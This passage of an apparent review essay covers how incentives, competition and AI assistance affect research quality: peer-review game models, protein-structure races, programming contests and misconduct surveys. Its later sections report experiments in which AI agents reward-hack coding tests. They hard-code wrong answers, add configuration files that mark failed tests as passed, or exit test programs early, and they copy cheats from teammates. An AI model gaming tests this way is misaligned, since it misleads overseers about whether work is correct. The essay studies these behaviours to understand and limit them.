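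Reviewers who adapt quickly can also do harm. When the community starts with 70% acceptance-oriented authors and 10% low-effort reviews, it is the reviewers who drift toward shortcuts, so the community declines if they adapt four times as fast as authors and recovers if they adapt a quarter as fast. But across a grid of 1,681 starting points, faster reviewers led to the good state more often: 462 points ended there when reviewers adapted slowly, 532 when both groups adapted at the same speed, and 642 when reviewers adapted quickly. These counts describe this example and aren't probabilities for any real conference.

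Doubling the output of acceptance-oriented authors has a more drastic effect, because it makes the good state unstable. Even if every reviewer is careful, two acceptance-oriented papers yield 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for one exploratory paper, so authors prefer acceptance-oriented work. An output advantage of about 29% is enough, because 1.29 × 0.35 is just over 0.45. If agents sped up exploratory work equally, authors would still prefer it under careful review, although the extra papers would add to the reviewers' load, which this calculation holds fixed.

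Total value rises in the doubled case, because each author contributes 2 × 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.78, more than the 0.65 from exploratory work. But this requires twice as many accepted papers, and the model doesn't include the time spent reading them.

### Getting out of the bad state

One remedy is to have outside experts carefully assess a fraction a of submissions, whatever the ordinary reviewers do. Authors then meet a cheap review with probability (1 − a)y, and their gain from acceptance-oriented work becomes α + β(1 − a)y. To guarantee recovery, this has to be negative even when every ordinary review is cheap (y = 1), which requires

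a > 1 + α/β = 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75

If more than 75% of submissions are carefully audited, authors return to exploratory work, the load on reviewers falls, and reviewers again benefit from reviewing carefully. This assumes that the auditors aren't drawn from the same overworked reviewers. If acceptance-oriented papers cost only 0.02, the audits would have to cover more than 95% of submissions.

The other remedy is a reward s for each careful reviewer. The gain from cheap reviewing is largest when every author does acceptance-oriented work (x = 1), so the reward has to exceed that gain:

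s > γ + κ = −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2

Reviewers change first in this case, and authors follow once fewer than a quarter of reviews are low-effort. The 0.2 is in units of reviewers' payoffs, which the model doesn't tie to money or to the value of an acceptance.

Weaker measures can still help a community that is near the boundary. Auditing half of all submissions would move the authors' threshold from one quarter to one half, and a reward of 0.1 would move the reviewers' threshold from one half to three quarters. Neither measure is sure to end shortcuts in a community where they are already the norm.

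Temporary support can have a lasting effect because it is needed only until ordinary incentives can sustain the recovery. Liu and colleagues started with 80% of authors acceptance-oriented and 80% of reviews low-effort, then added a reward of 0.3. Recovery lasted if the reward ran for at least 43 units of model time, which don't correspond to months. When they stopped it sooner, the community slid back. An impatient funder might well stop too soon, because acceptance-oriented work keeps spreading until fewer than a quarter of reviews are low-effort.

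You et al. are more optimistic about auditing and expect random checks on even a small share of accepted papers to discourage authors from writing papers merely to look good. The difference is mostly about penalties, since an audit in the game only replaces a low-effort review with a careful one. Suppose instead that auditors check 5% of accepted papers, and that every acceptance-oriented paper fails while every exploratory one passes. To cancel the 0.3 that authors gain when all reviews are low-effort, the penalty for failing an audit would have to be about nine times the value of an acceptance. You et al. also want audits to be corrective rather than punitive, which makes such a low audit rate hard to rely on.

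### How much depends on the assumptions

Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data. To estimate β, researchers would have to compare the outcomes of careful and cursory review for the same kinds of work. To estimate κ, they could vary reviewers' workloads and record how much checking the reviewers do. Counting who uses AI wouldn't be enough, because a reviewer may use it to check a paper more thoroughly. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment at a 2026 machine-learning conference in which permissive and restrictive AI policies for reviewers led to nearly the same scores and decisions.

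The trap disappears if the reviewers' side of the loop is removed. With κ at zero, both communities that the modelers tested, one mostly careful and one mostly taking shortcuts, ended up in the good state. AI could do this by making checking easier. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, trust it or verify it. In the model, readers verify a wider range of authors only if the effort of checking falls by a larger proportion than the effort of writing. In one example, they check every paper once writing takes half as much effort as before and checking takes a quarter as much. If only writing gets easier, the share of papers they check shrinks toward zero, and they trust or ignore the rest according to the author's reputation.

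Reviewers might also become more careful when there are more errors to catch. Liu and colleagues tried a version of the model in which careful reviewing becomes more rewarding as acceptance-oriented work spreads, and the community cycled endlessly between good and bad periods. The new assumption seems at least as plausible as the original one, particularly if reviewers get credit for the errors they find.

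On the authors' side, the doubtful assumption is that low-effort reviewing favors acceptance-oriented work. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) treats low-effort AI reports as pure noise, so polishing a paper helps less when more reviewers use them. But noise alone wouldn't remove the trap. If low-effort reviewers in the illustrative case accepted both kinds of paper equally often, authors would still prefer the kind that takes less effort to produce, and their threshold would move only from one quarter to one half. The trap disappeared when the modelers assumed that low-effort reviewers favor exploratory work even more strongly than careful reviewers do. That assumption is hard to reconcile with tests in which AI reviewers accepted convincing fabricated papers.

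An AI reviewer can also filter out correct work by preferring papers that agree with it. Suppose the AI is wrong about some question, while independent authors get it right 80% of the time. The AI accepts the 20% of papers that share its error. Kuhle calculates that if it accepts fewer than a quarter of the correct papers, most published papers will be wrong, even if no author used AI.

It's also unclear whether a bad state would last. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model a similar loop among human scientists. More submissions overload the good reviewers, reviews become less accurate, and more authors take a chance on journals that would otherwise be out of reach. But submissions and accuracy slowly return to their earlier levels after a one-time surge in submissions. In such a system, a temporary reward would bring only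 temporary improvement. Bergstrom and Gross suggest breaking the loop by paying reviewers enough to keep accuracy steady as submissions grow.

Better incentives for reviewers may not be enough either. In Achim (2026), *The Verification Bottleneck*, an editor allocates reviewers' time as well as possible, but verified knowledge still eventually stops growing, and can shrink, as research becomes easier to produce. This happens because the editor treats ambitious projects as a sign of ability, and weaker researchers become able to imitate those projects. The loss disappears if the editor can observe quality directly.

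The basic game of Liu and colleagues has no competition, because one author's acceptance doesn't reduce another's chances. They added competition by capping accepted papers at 0.3 per author. In the community that started out mostly careful, reviewers stayed careful, but about a quarter of authors settled on acceptance-oriented work. At that point the cap halves every author's chance of acceptance, so exploratory work's advantage in acceptance shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, just enough to cover its extra cost. However, the cap reduces acceptances of both kinds of paper by the same proportion, and a journal that could pick the best submissions for its limited slots might reward exploratory work more.

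## Data and surveys on competition among human scientists

Measuring how competition affects a field requires many comparable projects, a way to tell which ones had rivals, and an objective measure of quality. Structural biology, which works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, comes unusually close to offering all three, and it supplies the best evidence that racing lowers quality. The evidence on contests and misconduct is more mixed. It suggests that competition can improve the best result while making the typical one worse, and that pressure leads scientists to cut corners more clearly than it leads them to commit fraud.

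### When to stop working on a protein

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, start from a model of two scientists who may be working on the same protein. Neither can see how far the other has got. Each spends resources trying to start the project, which in practice mostly means trying to grow a usable crystal of the protein. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work, m, before publishing:

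Expected payoff = e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π × first-place credit + (1 − π) × second-place credit]

P is the project's potential, the value of a perfect solution. Q(m) is the share of that potential the scientist achieves, which rises with time but ever more slowly. π is the chance of finishing first, and e^(−rm) discounts later rewards. Working longer therefore improves the result but delays the reward and makes a rival more likely to publish first.

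A project's potential multiplies its whole payoff, so it has no direct effect on the best time to stop. A scientist with no rivals would take equal care over an important protein and an obscure one. But important proteins attract more rivals, and the threat from them leads scientists to stop sooner. The model therefore predicts that scientists do their worst work on the most important questions. Tiokhin and colleagues' model has a similar trade-off, with sample size in place of working time.

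### Measuring quality and rivalry

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the study period. Most came from X-ray crystallography, in which a scientist grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them, and adjusts a model of the protein's atoms until it fits the resulting data. A scientist in a hurry can settle for a poorer crystal or stop adjusting the model sooner.

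Hill and Stein combined three measures into one quality index:

- Resolution is the finest spacing that the X-ray data can distinguish, much like the resolution of a photograph.
- R-free measures how badly the model fits about 10% of the data, which the scientist sets aside before fitting. It is a held-out test.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the model bends the protein's backbone at angles that real proteins rarely adopt.

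The archive's own software calculates or checks all three, including for old structures, so authors can't inflate them. The index measures how well scientists executed a project. It captures only part of reliability, because a blurry structure isn't necessarily wrong.

Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citation rank from facts known before the work began, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein. The predictions are rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in rank. They counted a project as part of a race if two teams deposited the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public. Deposits stay confidential until publication, so neither team could have copied the other.

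### What happened to the most promising proteins

The main sample has 20,434 newly solved structures, about four fifths of them from ordinary university and company laboratories. Among those, Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6%. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

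The same lead researchers did worse work on their more promising projects than on their others, by about half a standard deviation, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise simply because careless scientists choose famous proteins. Important proteins may also be harder to solve. Adjusting for molecule size, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the gap by only a tenth, but size may not capture every kind of difficulty.

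Hill and Stein therefore turned to structural genomics groups, publicly funded consortia that try to solve as wide a variety of proteins as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only 19% of their structures ever appeared in a journal article, compared with 83% from other laboratories. The quality of the consortia's structures fell as potential rose, but much less steeply than in other laboratories. If important proteins were simply harder, the two declines should have been equally steep. The difference between the slopes suggests that competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months. On low-potential proteins, where there was little reason to race, both kinds of laboratory did about equally well.

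The comparison isn't perfect, because the consortia had larger teams and tended to work on smaller, less-studied proteins. But these differences could explain the result only if they mattered more for important proteins than for obscure ones. The consortia also deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely wrote accompanying papers. So speed doesn't have to lower quality, and whether it does depends on which part of the work a scientist skips.

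A more direct test gives weaker support. Structures that were in a race differed in quality from those that weren't by only 0.018 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. Hill and Stein argue that this test understates the effect because scientists respond to rivals they fear, and the archive shows only the races that happened. They therefore also compared human proteins with those of other species, which attract less competition. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and an increase of that size was associated with work that took about two months less and quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. This estimate assumes that whether a protein is human affects the quality of its structure only through competition. It also can't be extrapolated far, since it would imply that going from no chance of a race to a certain one lowers quality by seven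 standard deviations.

A survey experiment avoids some of these problems because Hill and Stein assigned the level of competition at random. They asked 309 structural biologists how they would finish an imaginary project. Those told a rival was very likely planned to spend 11 months on it, compared with 17 months for those told a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list that included repeating key experiments and reviewing code. The drop was between 5% and 10% for the experiments themselves. Results were broadly similar among 8,237 researchers across several fields, from ecology to condensed-matter physics, although fewer than one in ten of those invited completed the survey.

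Cutting the time by a third while cutting the checks by only a few percent seems a little implausible. Respondents may have planned to work longer hours or may not have wanted to admit how much checking they would skip.

### Repairing rushed work

Hill and Stein looked at the best structure eventually deposited for each protein and found that later scientists had recovered about three quarters of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting almost from scratch. If a careful job takes a year and a rushed one takes six months, doing the rushed job first means it takes a year and a half of work to reach the same quality.

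Solving a typical protein structure again costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein counted between 18,963 and 54,816 repeat structures, depending on how strictly they defined a repeat that improves quality. At $80,000 to $160,000 each, the repeats made since the archive opened in 1971 cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total. The top figure probably overstates the harm from racing, because it includes every repeat, whether or not it improved on the original. Scientists also solve a protein again for other reasons, such as to see it bound to a different molecule.

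The total leaves out the harm from waiting for better structures. The first improvement took 3.1 years to appear on average, and the best version 4.1 years. This delay matters for drug design, which needs higher-quality structures than basic biology does. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures missed a proposed threshold for resolution, and about 45% missed one for R-free. But racing also made a usable first version available sooner, a benefit Hill and Stein didn't try to quantify. They don't recommend less competition overall.

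Structural biologists once limited the damage from competition by usually leaving a protein alone after another laboratory announced that it had crystallized it. Laboratories still competed to crystallize proteins, where luck matters most and extra teams help, but the custom reduced competition in the later work, where patience improves the result. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

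### How much the loser loses

The pressure to rush depends on how much worse it is to finish second. Many economic models assume that the winner takes everything. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tested that assumption on 1,611 races in the same archive, in which the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's became public. The losers had finished the work, so the difference between the teams' later outcomes mostly reflects how editors and readers treat being second.

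In one of these races, a team in Leiden collected its data on a protein complex seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but the Irvine team deposited its structure a week before Leiden did and published in *Science*. The Leiden paper appeared in a more specialized journal two months later and reported that the two structures were essentially the same. It received 39 citations over five years, compared with 52 for the Irvine paper.

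Across all the races, scooped projects were 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published, from a base of 88% for winners. They were 6 percentage points less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, from a base of 32%. They received 21% fewer citations, so the loser received 44% of the pair's total. Winners were slightly more likely to come from highly ranked universities, but adjusting for the teams' records barely changed the results.

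Differences in where papers are published account for nearly three quarters of the citation loss from being scooped. Among papers in the same journal, the scooped one received only about 4% fewer citations. Scooped papers released within a month of the winner's lost no citations, while those released eight months later lost about half. A well-known team that beat an obscure one got 65% of the two teams' combined citations, but an obscure team that beat a well-known one got only 46%, fewer than the team it had beaten.

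The careers of scooped scientists suffered somewhat more than these figures suggest. Over the next five years, their later work received 20% fewer citations, and newer researchers were 12% less likely to publish anything else in the life sciences.

So these races are far from winner-take-all, at least for teams that have nearly finished. Teams scooped earlier did somewhat worse, with 28% fewer citations, even though they spent an extra 1.4 years on average and often broadened their papers to cover how the protein works. Teams that gave up before depositing anything don't appear in the data, so losing early could do more harm than these figures show.

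Scientists expect much worse outcomes than actual races produce. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project. The last column of the table covers the races that most resemble this scenario.

| | Biologists' expectation | All projects or races | Most similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
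| Chance of publishing if scooped | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost if scooped | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Some respondents may have counted partly overlapping papers as scoops, which would explain part of the gap in the first row but not how pessimistic they were about what happens after a scoop.

This pessimism could cause scientists to rush more than the real rewards justify. Suppose a scientist can spend 12 months on a project and reach a quality of 0.8, or spend six months and reach 0.7. A rival will spend 12 months, and is equally likely to have started at any time from a year earlier to a year later. The scientist has a 50% chance of finishing first by taking 12 months and a 75% chance by taking six. Each option's value is its quality times the expected share of credit, ignoring the benefit of getting credit sooner. If the credit splits 56 to 44, as it did in the data, taking 12 months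 is worth 0.40 and rushing 0.37. If the scientist expects the 71-to-29 split implied by the survey, rushing seems better, at 0.42, while taking 12 months is still worth 0.40. With winner-take-all rewards, rushing would be worth 0.53.

The modest penalty for losing also helps reliability, because most scooped teams still publish and a race often produces two independent solutions of the same protein. The Leiden team replicated Irvine's work without setting out to. Such accidental replications should become more common where journals agree to consider scooped papers.

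### More rivals, worse averages and better winners

Software contests show a more favorable side of competition. TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, gives entrants 75 minutes to write code for three problems and scores it with automatic tests. It divides the entrants, often several hundred, into virtual rooms of at most 20 and awards prizes and recognition by rank within each room. Entrants in many rooms therefore work on the same problem at the same time, but with different numbers of direct rivals. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) used data on 9,661 of these contests, covering 645 problems.

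Adding rivals lowered scores throughout the distribution, probably because each entrant had less chance of winning and so less reason to try hard. But more entrants also meant more attempts, which raised the chance that somebody would find an exceptional solution. The best score fell less than the others.

Which effect was larger depended on the problem. Boudreau and colleagues treated a problem as more uncertain if it drew on several areas of knowledge, such as graph theory and text processing, because no standard method would solve it. On these problems, extra rivals discouraged the other entrants less and improved the best result. On more routine problems, they made even the best result worse.

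For example, suppose ten programmers each have a 5% chance of finding the right approach to an unfamiliar problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. If ten more join and everyone's chance falls to 4.5% because they all put in less effort, the chance that at least one succeeds still rises to 60%. On a routine problem, nearly everyone already knows the approach and effort decides how well they carry it out, so newcomers add little and discourage the others from trying as hard.

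*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* shows that some highly skilled entrants may try harder as the number of entrants grows, because they expect to need a better solution to win. This corrects an earlier theory that everyone would try less hard. TopCoder's data show little sign of this effect on average, since high scores fell more than low ones in absolute terms.

TopCoder also rewards rivals for finding each other's mistakes. After the programming phase, entrants can read the code of others in their room and submit a test that they think will break it. A successful challenge earns 50 points, and the code's author loses all the points for that problem. A failed challenge loses the challenger 25 points, so challenging is worthwhile only for entrants who think their chance of success is above one third. TopCoder then adds every successful test to the set it uses to score all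 entrants. Boudreau and colleagues didn't measure how many errors these challenges caught, but the scoring rewards refutation and discourages careless accusations, which ordinary scientific publishing seldom does.

These results also depend on a good verifier. The sponsor of a software contest wants one excellent program and can throw the rest away, because automatic tests identify the best one fairly well. In much of science, researchers publish the weak entries too, and readers have to work out which to believe.

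### Haste, questionable practices and fraud

For *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (2007), Anderson, Ronning and colleagues held focus groups with 51 early- and mid-career scientists in the United States. Participants connected competition with secrecy, strategic game-playing, interference with peer review, careless work, and sabotage of others' ability to use one's own results. Focus groups are good at revealing what kinds of harm occur, but they can't show how common each kind is or whether the same people would have behaved better with fewer rivals.

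*Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices, Research Misconduct and Their Potential Explanatory Factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) analyzed the answers that 6,813 researchers in all fields gave to the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity. The questions about fabricating and falsifying data used a randomized response method, which mixes chance into the answers so that no individual "yes" proves guilt. The paper estimated that 4.3% of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years and 4.2% had falsified it.

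Lesser failings were far more common. Just over half of the respondents said they frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices. The most common, at 17.5%, was failing to submit valid negative studies for publication, which is a form of selective reporting.

Researchers who felt more pressure to publish were somewhat more likely to engage in these practices often (odds ratio 1.22). Different factors stood out for fabrication and falsification. Researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct had lower odds of committing it (odds ratio 0.62), and those who subscribed more strongly to scientific norms also reported less of it. These are correlations among people who chose to answer, and someone who cuts corners may be inclined to blame pressure for it.

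The metascientist Daniele Fanelli tested the effect of pressure to publish without relying on self-reports. In *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?* (2010), Fanelli examined 1,316 hypothesis-testing papers by authors based in the United States. Papers from states where academics published more per person were more likely to report support for the hypothesis. This pattern would be expected if pressure encouraged selective reporting, but academics in productive states might also choose better hypotheses or run stronger studies.

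Fanelli's studies of misconduct provide evidence against pressure to publish as a cause. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage, Not Gender or Pressures to Publish, Affect Scientific Integrity* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015) compared 611 papers retracted in 2010 and 2011 with 1,181 unretracted papers from the same journals and issues. Most retractions result from misconduct, so if pressure to publish caused misconduct, one would expect more retractions among prolific authors and in countries known for high pressure. Retractions were less likely in both cases. They were more likely in countries without policies on research integrity, among researchers early in their careers, and in countries that pay scientists cash for publications.

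A retraction also requires somebody to notice the problem and a journal to act, so the comparison could partly reflect who gets caught. Fanelli, Costas and colleagues (2019) reduced this bias by studying papers with duplicated images that investigators had found by systematically screening one journal, and comparing each paper with two controls. The duplications most likely to be deliberate were again linked to cash rewards and weak national policies, and they found no clear support for the idea that pressure to publish was to blame.

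The findings are reasonably consistent if haste and fraud have different causes. Pressure plausibly makes many researchers stop early, skip a check or leave a null result unpublished. Few respond by inventing data, and whether they do seems to depend more on the local culture and the chance of being caught than on pressure. Incentives may still matter for fraud, given its link with cash payments. A direct payment for each paper may tempt people in a way that general career pressure doesn't, although countries that pay cash also differ in other ways.

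Common failings such as selective reporting could easily harm the reliability of the literature more than rare misconduct such as fabrication, because selective reporting alone can sharply lower the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of claimed findings that are true.

### Which findings could apply to agents

Hill and Stein give three conditions for their result to hold in another field. Researchers must agree on which projects are promising, losing a race must hurt the loser, and extra time must steadily improve the work. None of these conditions depends on researchers having careers, so they could also hold for AI agents. Copies of one model will often agree about what looks promising, and a company that fears losing a race can stop its agents early even if they would keep working indefinitely. People still decide when to announce many of the results, and they may overestimate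 the risk of being scooped, as structural biologists do.

The condition about time will often not hold. A mathematical proof usually depends on a breakthrough, and a proof checker can reject an unfinished proof, so hurrying is more likely to produce no result than a poor one. Experiments with cells or crystals meet the condition much better, whether humans or AI agents direct them.

Extra attempts helped in the TopCoder contests mostly because they raised the chance that one would be very good, so they should also help among agents whose attempts differ enough from each other. The drop in effort is less likely to apply to agents, because they don't get discouraged by having many rivals, although an operator might respond by giving its agent a smaller computing budget. Large contests among agents could therefore have the benefit of many entrants without much of the drop in effort.

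They would also inflate the winning score. Suppose that all the entrants are equally good and that random error in the scores follows a bell curve. With 20 entrants, the winner's score will exceed its true quality by about 1.9 standard deviations of that error on average. With 1,000 entrants, the excess is about 3.2. The top score on a leaderboard would therefore rise as the field grew, even if the entrants were no better.

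The findings on fraud depend most on human motives. Scientists who fabricate data may want a job, a grant or a cash bonus, and those who refrain may fear disgrace or believe in scientific norms. A higher chance of detection deters them because they can imagine the consequences. For an agent, detection helps only if someone acts on it, for example by discarding the result or changing the agent's training. A training process that rewards every accepted result is more like paying cash for publications than like general career pressure, so Fanelli's null results offer limited reassurance about agents.

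Agents could avoid some of the less serious failings. In the Dutch survey, 14.5% of researchers admitted to frequently keeping inadequate notes, which automatic logging can largely prevent. Leaving out negative results is harder to fix because it comes from wanting an impressive paper, not from fatigue, and an agent's operator can have the same motive as a human scientist.

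## Experiments on how cheating starts and spreads among agents

Hill and Stein had to infer the effect of competition largely from which proteins happened to attract rivals. With AI agents, an experimenter can run the same model thousands of times and change one line of its input. Only a few of the experiments described here involve competition. Most study reward hacking in programming tasks, where it is fairly easy to detect, or rule-breaking in business settings.

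### A problem that correct code can't pass

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to change the tests or write code that treated the test inputs as special cases. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why.

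An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the problem. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer whenever it received that test's input. A detector flagged suspicious submissions. Language models then checked each flagged submission without knowing which condition the agent was in.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, a verifier labeled each entry as accepted if the code passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct work.

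No agent's success reduced another's, because every agent on a team could have its work accepted and there was no scarce prize, rank or credit to win. The experiments isolate the effects of seeing a cheat and of seeing it accepted, but don't measure the effect of rivalry.

### The first cheats

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. In a follow-up experiment, Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to teamwork itself. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Cheating rose to 44% among lone agents when Vaid added the sentence to their instructions, and fell to 6% in teams when Vaid removed it.

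Agents in Vaid's experiments were explicitly told not to cheat, but a plain description of the scoring was enough to make many of them do it. This matters for competition too, because the organizers of any contest have to tell entrants how to win.

A large swarm would probably contain a first cheat even without that sentence. If 16 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated would be 69%. But the rate varies a lot between problems. On the problem used in another of Vaid's experiments, only 2 of 314 agents with an empty record cheated.

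### Copying a teammate

Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents weren't randomly assigned to see a cheat, and teams in which an agent cheated early may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. One planted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% with the older GPT-4.1.

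Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat. They may treat its acceptance as permission, or the cheat may show them a method that works when no correct program does. Both seem to contribute. While 7% of agents cheated alone, about 64% copied a cheat when neither the record nor the instructions mentioned acceptance, and about 96% did so when there were signs of acceptance. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that seeing the method accounts for more of the copying than the approval does.

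In one experiment, agents also copied cheats more often when other agents had written them (57% of cases) than when the experimenters had (13%). This difference might explain why a ready-made cheat had a much smaller effect in Vaid's first experiment, where it raised cheating among lone agents only from 7% to 20%.

Agents carried the habit of cheating over to new problems within the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% against 32%). Starting new sessions may therefore be an easy precaution, as long as the old code isn't carried over.

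### Rejecting a cheat after others have seen it

Better checking was of limited help. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, and 34% of these agents still cheated. The experiment lacked a control group that saw no cheat, so it's hard to tell how much of the 34% came from seeing the cheat. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time without the sentence about acceptance and 44% of the time with it.

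Reversing an acceptance had a clearer effect. When Vaid left the accepted cheat in the record but added a line saying that an audit had overturned the decision and penalized the cheat's author, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An admission that the test was wrong had a large effect on GPT-4.1, which then copied the cheat in 44% of cases instead of 86%, but a smaller one on GPT-5.6 Luna (81% instead of 95%).

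In each of these cases the cheat stayed where other agents could read it. Vaid suggests labeling code as accepted only after it passes hidden (held-out) tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread. In research, deleting failed and rejected attempts would remove part of the record that readers need to detect selective reporting.

### Networks of 256 agents

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and another 64 planted agents always submitted correct code.

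On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbors were also each other's neighbors, but the experiment was too small to establish whether that difference was real.

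On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though the same kind of planted cheater was present. One cheat can therefore spread widely or not at all depending on the task, and two problems are too few to tell which is more typical.

Seeing teammates fail honestly also encouraged cheating a little. Agents that saw six teammates submit correct code that failed the test cheated 14% of the time, compared with 0% for agents that saw an empty record. A leaderboard full of honest entries with bad scores might have a similar effect.

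### Warnings from honest agents

Warnings greatly reduced cheating if they arrived before the cheat was accepted. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, copying of an unlabeled cheat fell from 64% to 21%. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference. In a record with one cheater among six teammates, 76% of agents cheated with no warning, 15% after one warning and about 3% after two.

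Most of this protection disappeared when the cheat was labeled as accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat and 82% copied an accepted one. A warning placed above the honest agent's own code in the record had almost no effect. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. Vaid suggests that timing helps explain why honest agents in an observed research swarm of 100 agents failed to stop a cheat they had reported.

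Rivalry could plausibly make honest agents quicker to report cheating, since an agent that loses a contest to a cheat has a reason to expose it, whereas Vaid's honest agents gained nothing by posting a warning. But a rival also has a reason to copy the cheat or make false accusations, and none of these experiments tested which motive would be stronger.

### Large differences between models

About four fifths of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the figures above describe one model. Every OpenAI model tested and two small open models cheated more when they could see an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

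That result doesn't show that Claude Opus 5.5 is safe to use for research. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) placed opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task and compared nine agents working alone. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, at 11%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 the highest, at 78%. But in the mathematical research task, which was to prove an open conjecture independently, Claude Opus 5.5 opened a planted archive containing a claimed proof in 62% of its attempts. The nine agents' rates on this task ranged from 52% to 98%. Opening the archive violates the expectation of independent work but doesn't make the resulting proof false, so it is more a problem of credit than of reliability.

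Phan and colleagues presented some tasks as tournaments but didn't systematically compare them with the same tasks outside a contest. They criticize tests built on impossible problems because an agent may reasonably think the task is broken and try to repair it. This objection applies less to Vaid's experiments, where the instructions explicitly banned the repair and offered a way to report the fault.

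### Cheats that agents learn from each other's code

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied coding problems that could be solved without cheating. They trained small open models on documents about how testing software works, then rewarded them for passing tests until they learned to cheat. One model learned to add a configuration file that made failed tests show up as passes, and another learned to end the test program early with a signal of success. Hu and colleagues counted code as cheating only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter version of them.

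They then showed this code, taken from other problems, to 14 models that hadn't gone through the training. With ten examples of the configuration-file trick, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 85% of problems and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77%. The newer Claude Opus 5 cheated on 17% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 0.4%. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in Vaid's experiments, where the OpenAI models copied and the Anthropic model didn't, so neither ranking is likely to hold for every task. GPT-5.5's low rate also depended on having only one attempt. When its first attempt failed and it could see why and try again, it cheated in about 25% of cases.

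Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common. Suppose each agent reads k passing programs written by earlier agents. Let θ be the chance that it cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u the chance that it passes honestly when it sees none. While cheats are still rare, their share of the passing programs is multiplied at each step by about

R = kθ / u

Cheating dies out if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.56 on an easy problem where 90% of honest attempts pass, and 1.67 on a hard one where 30% do. R is higher on hard problems because they produce fewer honest successes to dilute the cheats. This is bad for research, where the most valuable problems are usually hard. Vaid's faulty tests are the extreme case, because no honest attempt could pass.

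The experiments partly matched the theory. On hard problems, chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents cheated more at each step after the original cheater had left, and they justified the cheat more often and more persuasively in their code comments.

In one test that came close to competition, a coordinating agent chose one of four coders for each task, using their past submissions and test results. Several of the models tested as coordinator chose a coder trained to cheat more often than they chose the same coder without that training. This could happen even if the coordinator neither cheated nor approved of cheating. The selection resembles Smaldino and McElreath's model, in which careless laboratories spread because they appear productive. It would also give a cheating research agent more chances to influence its colleagues.

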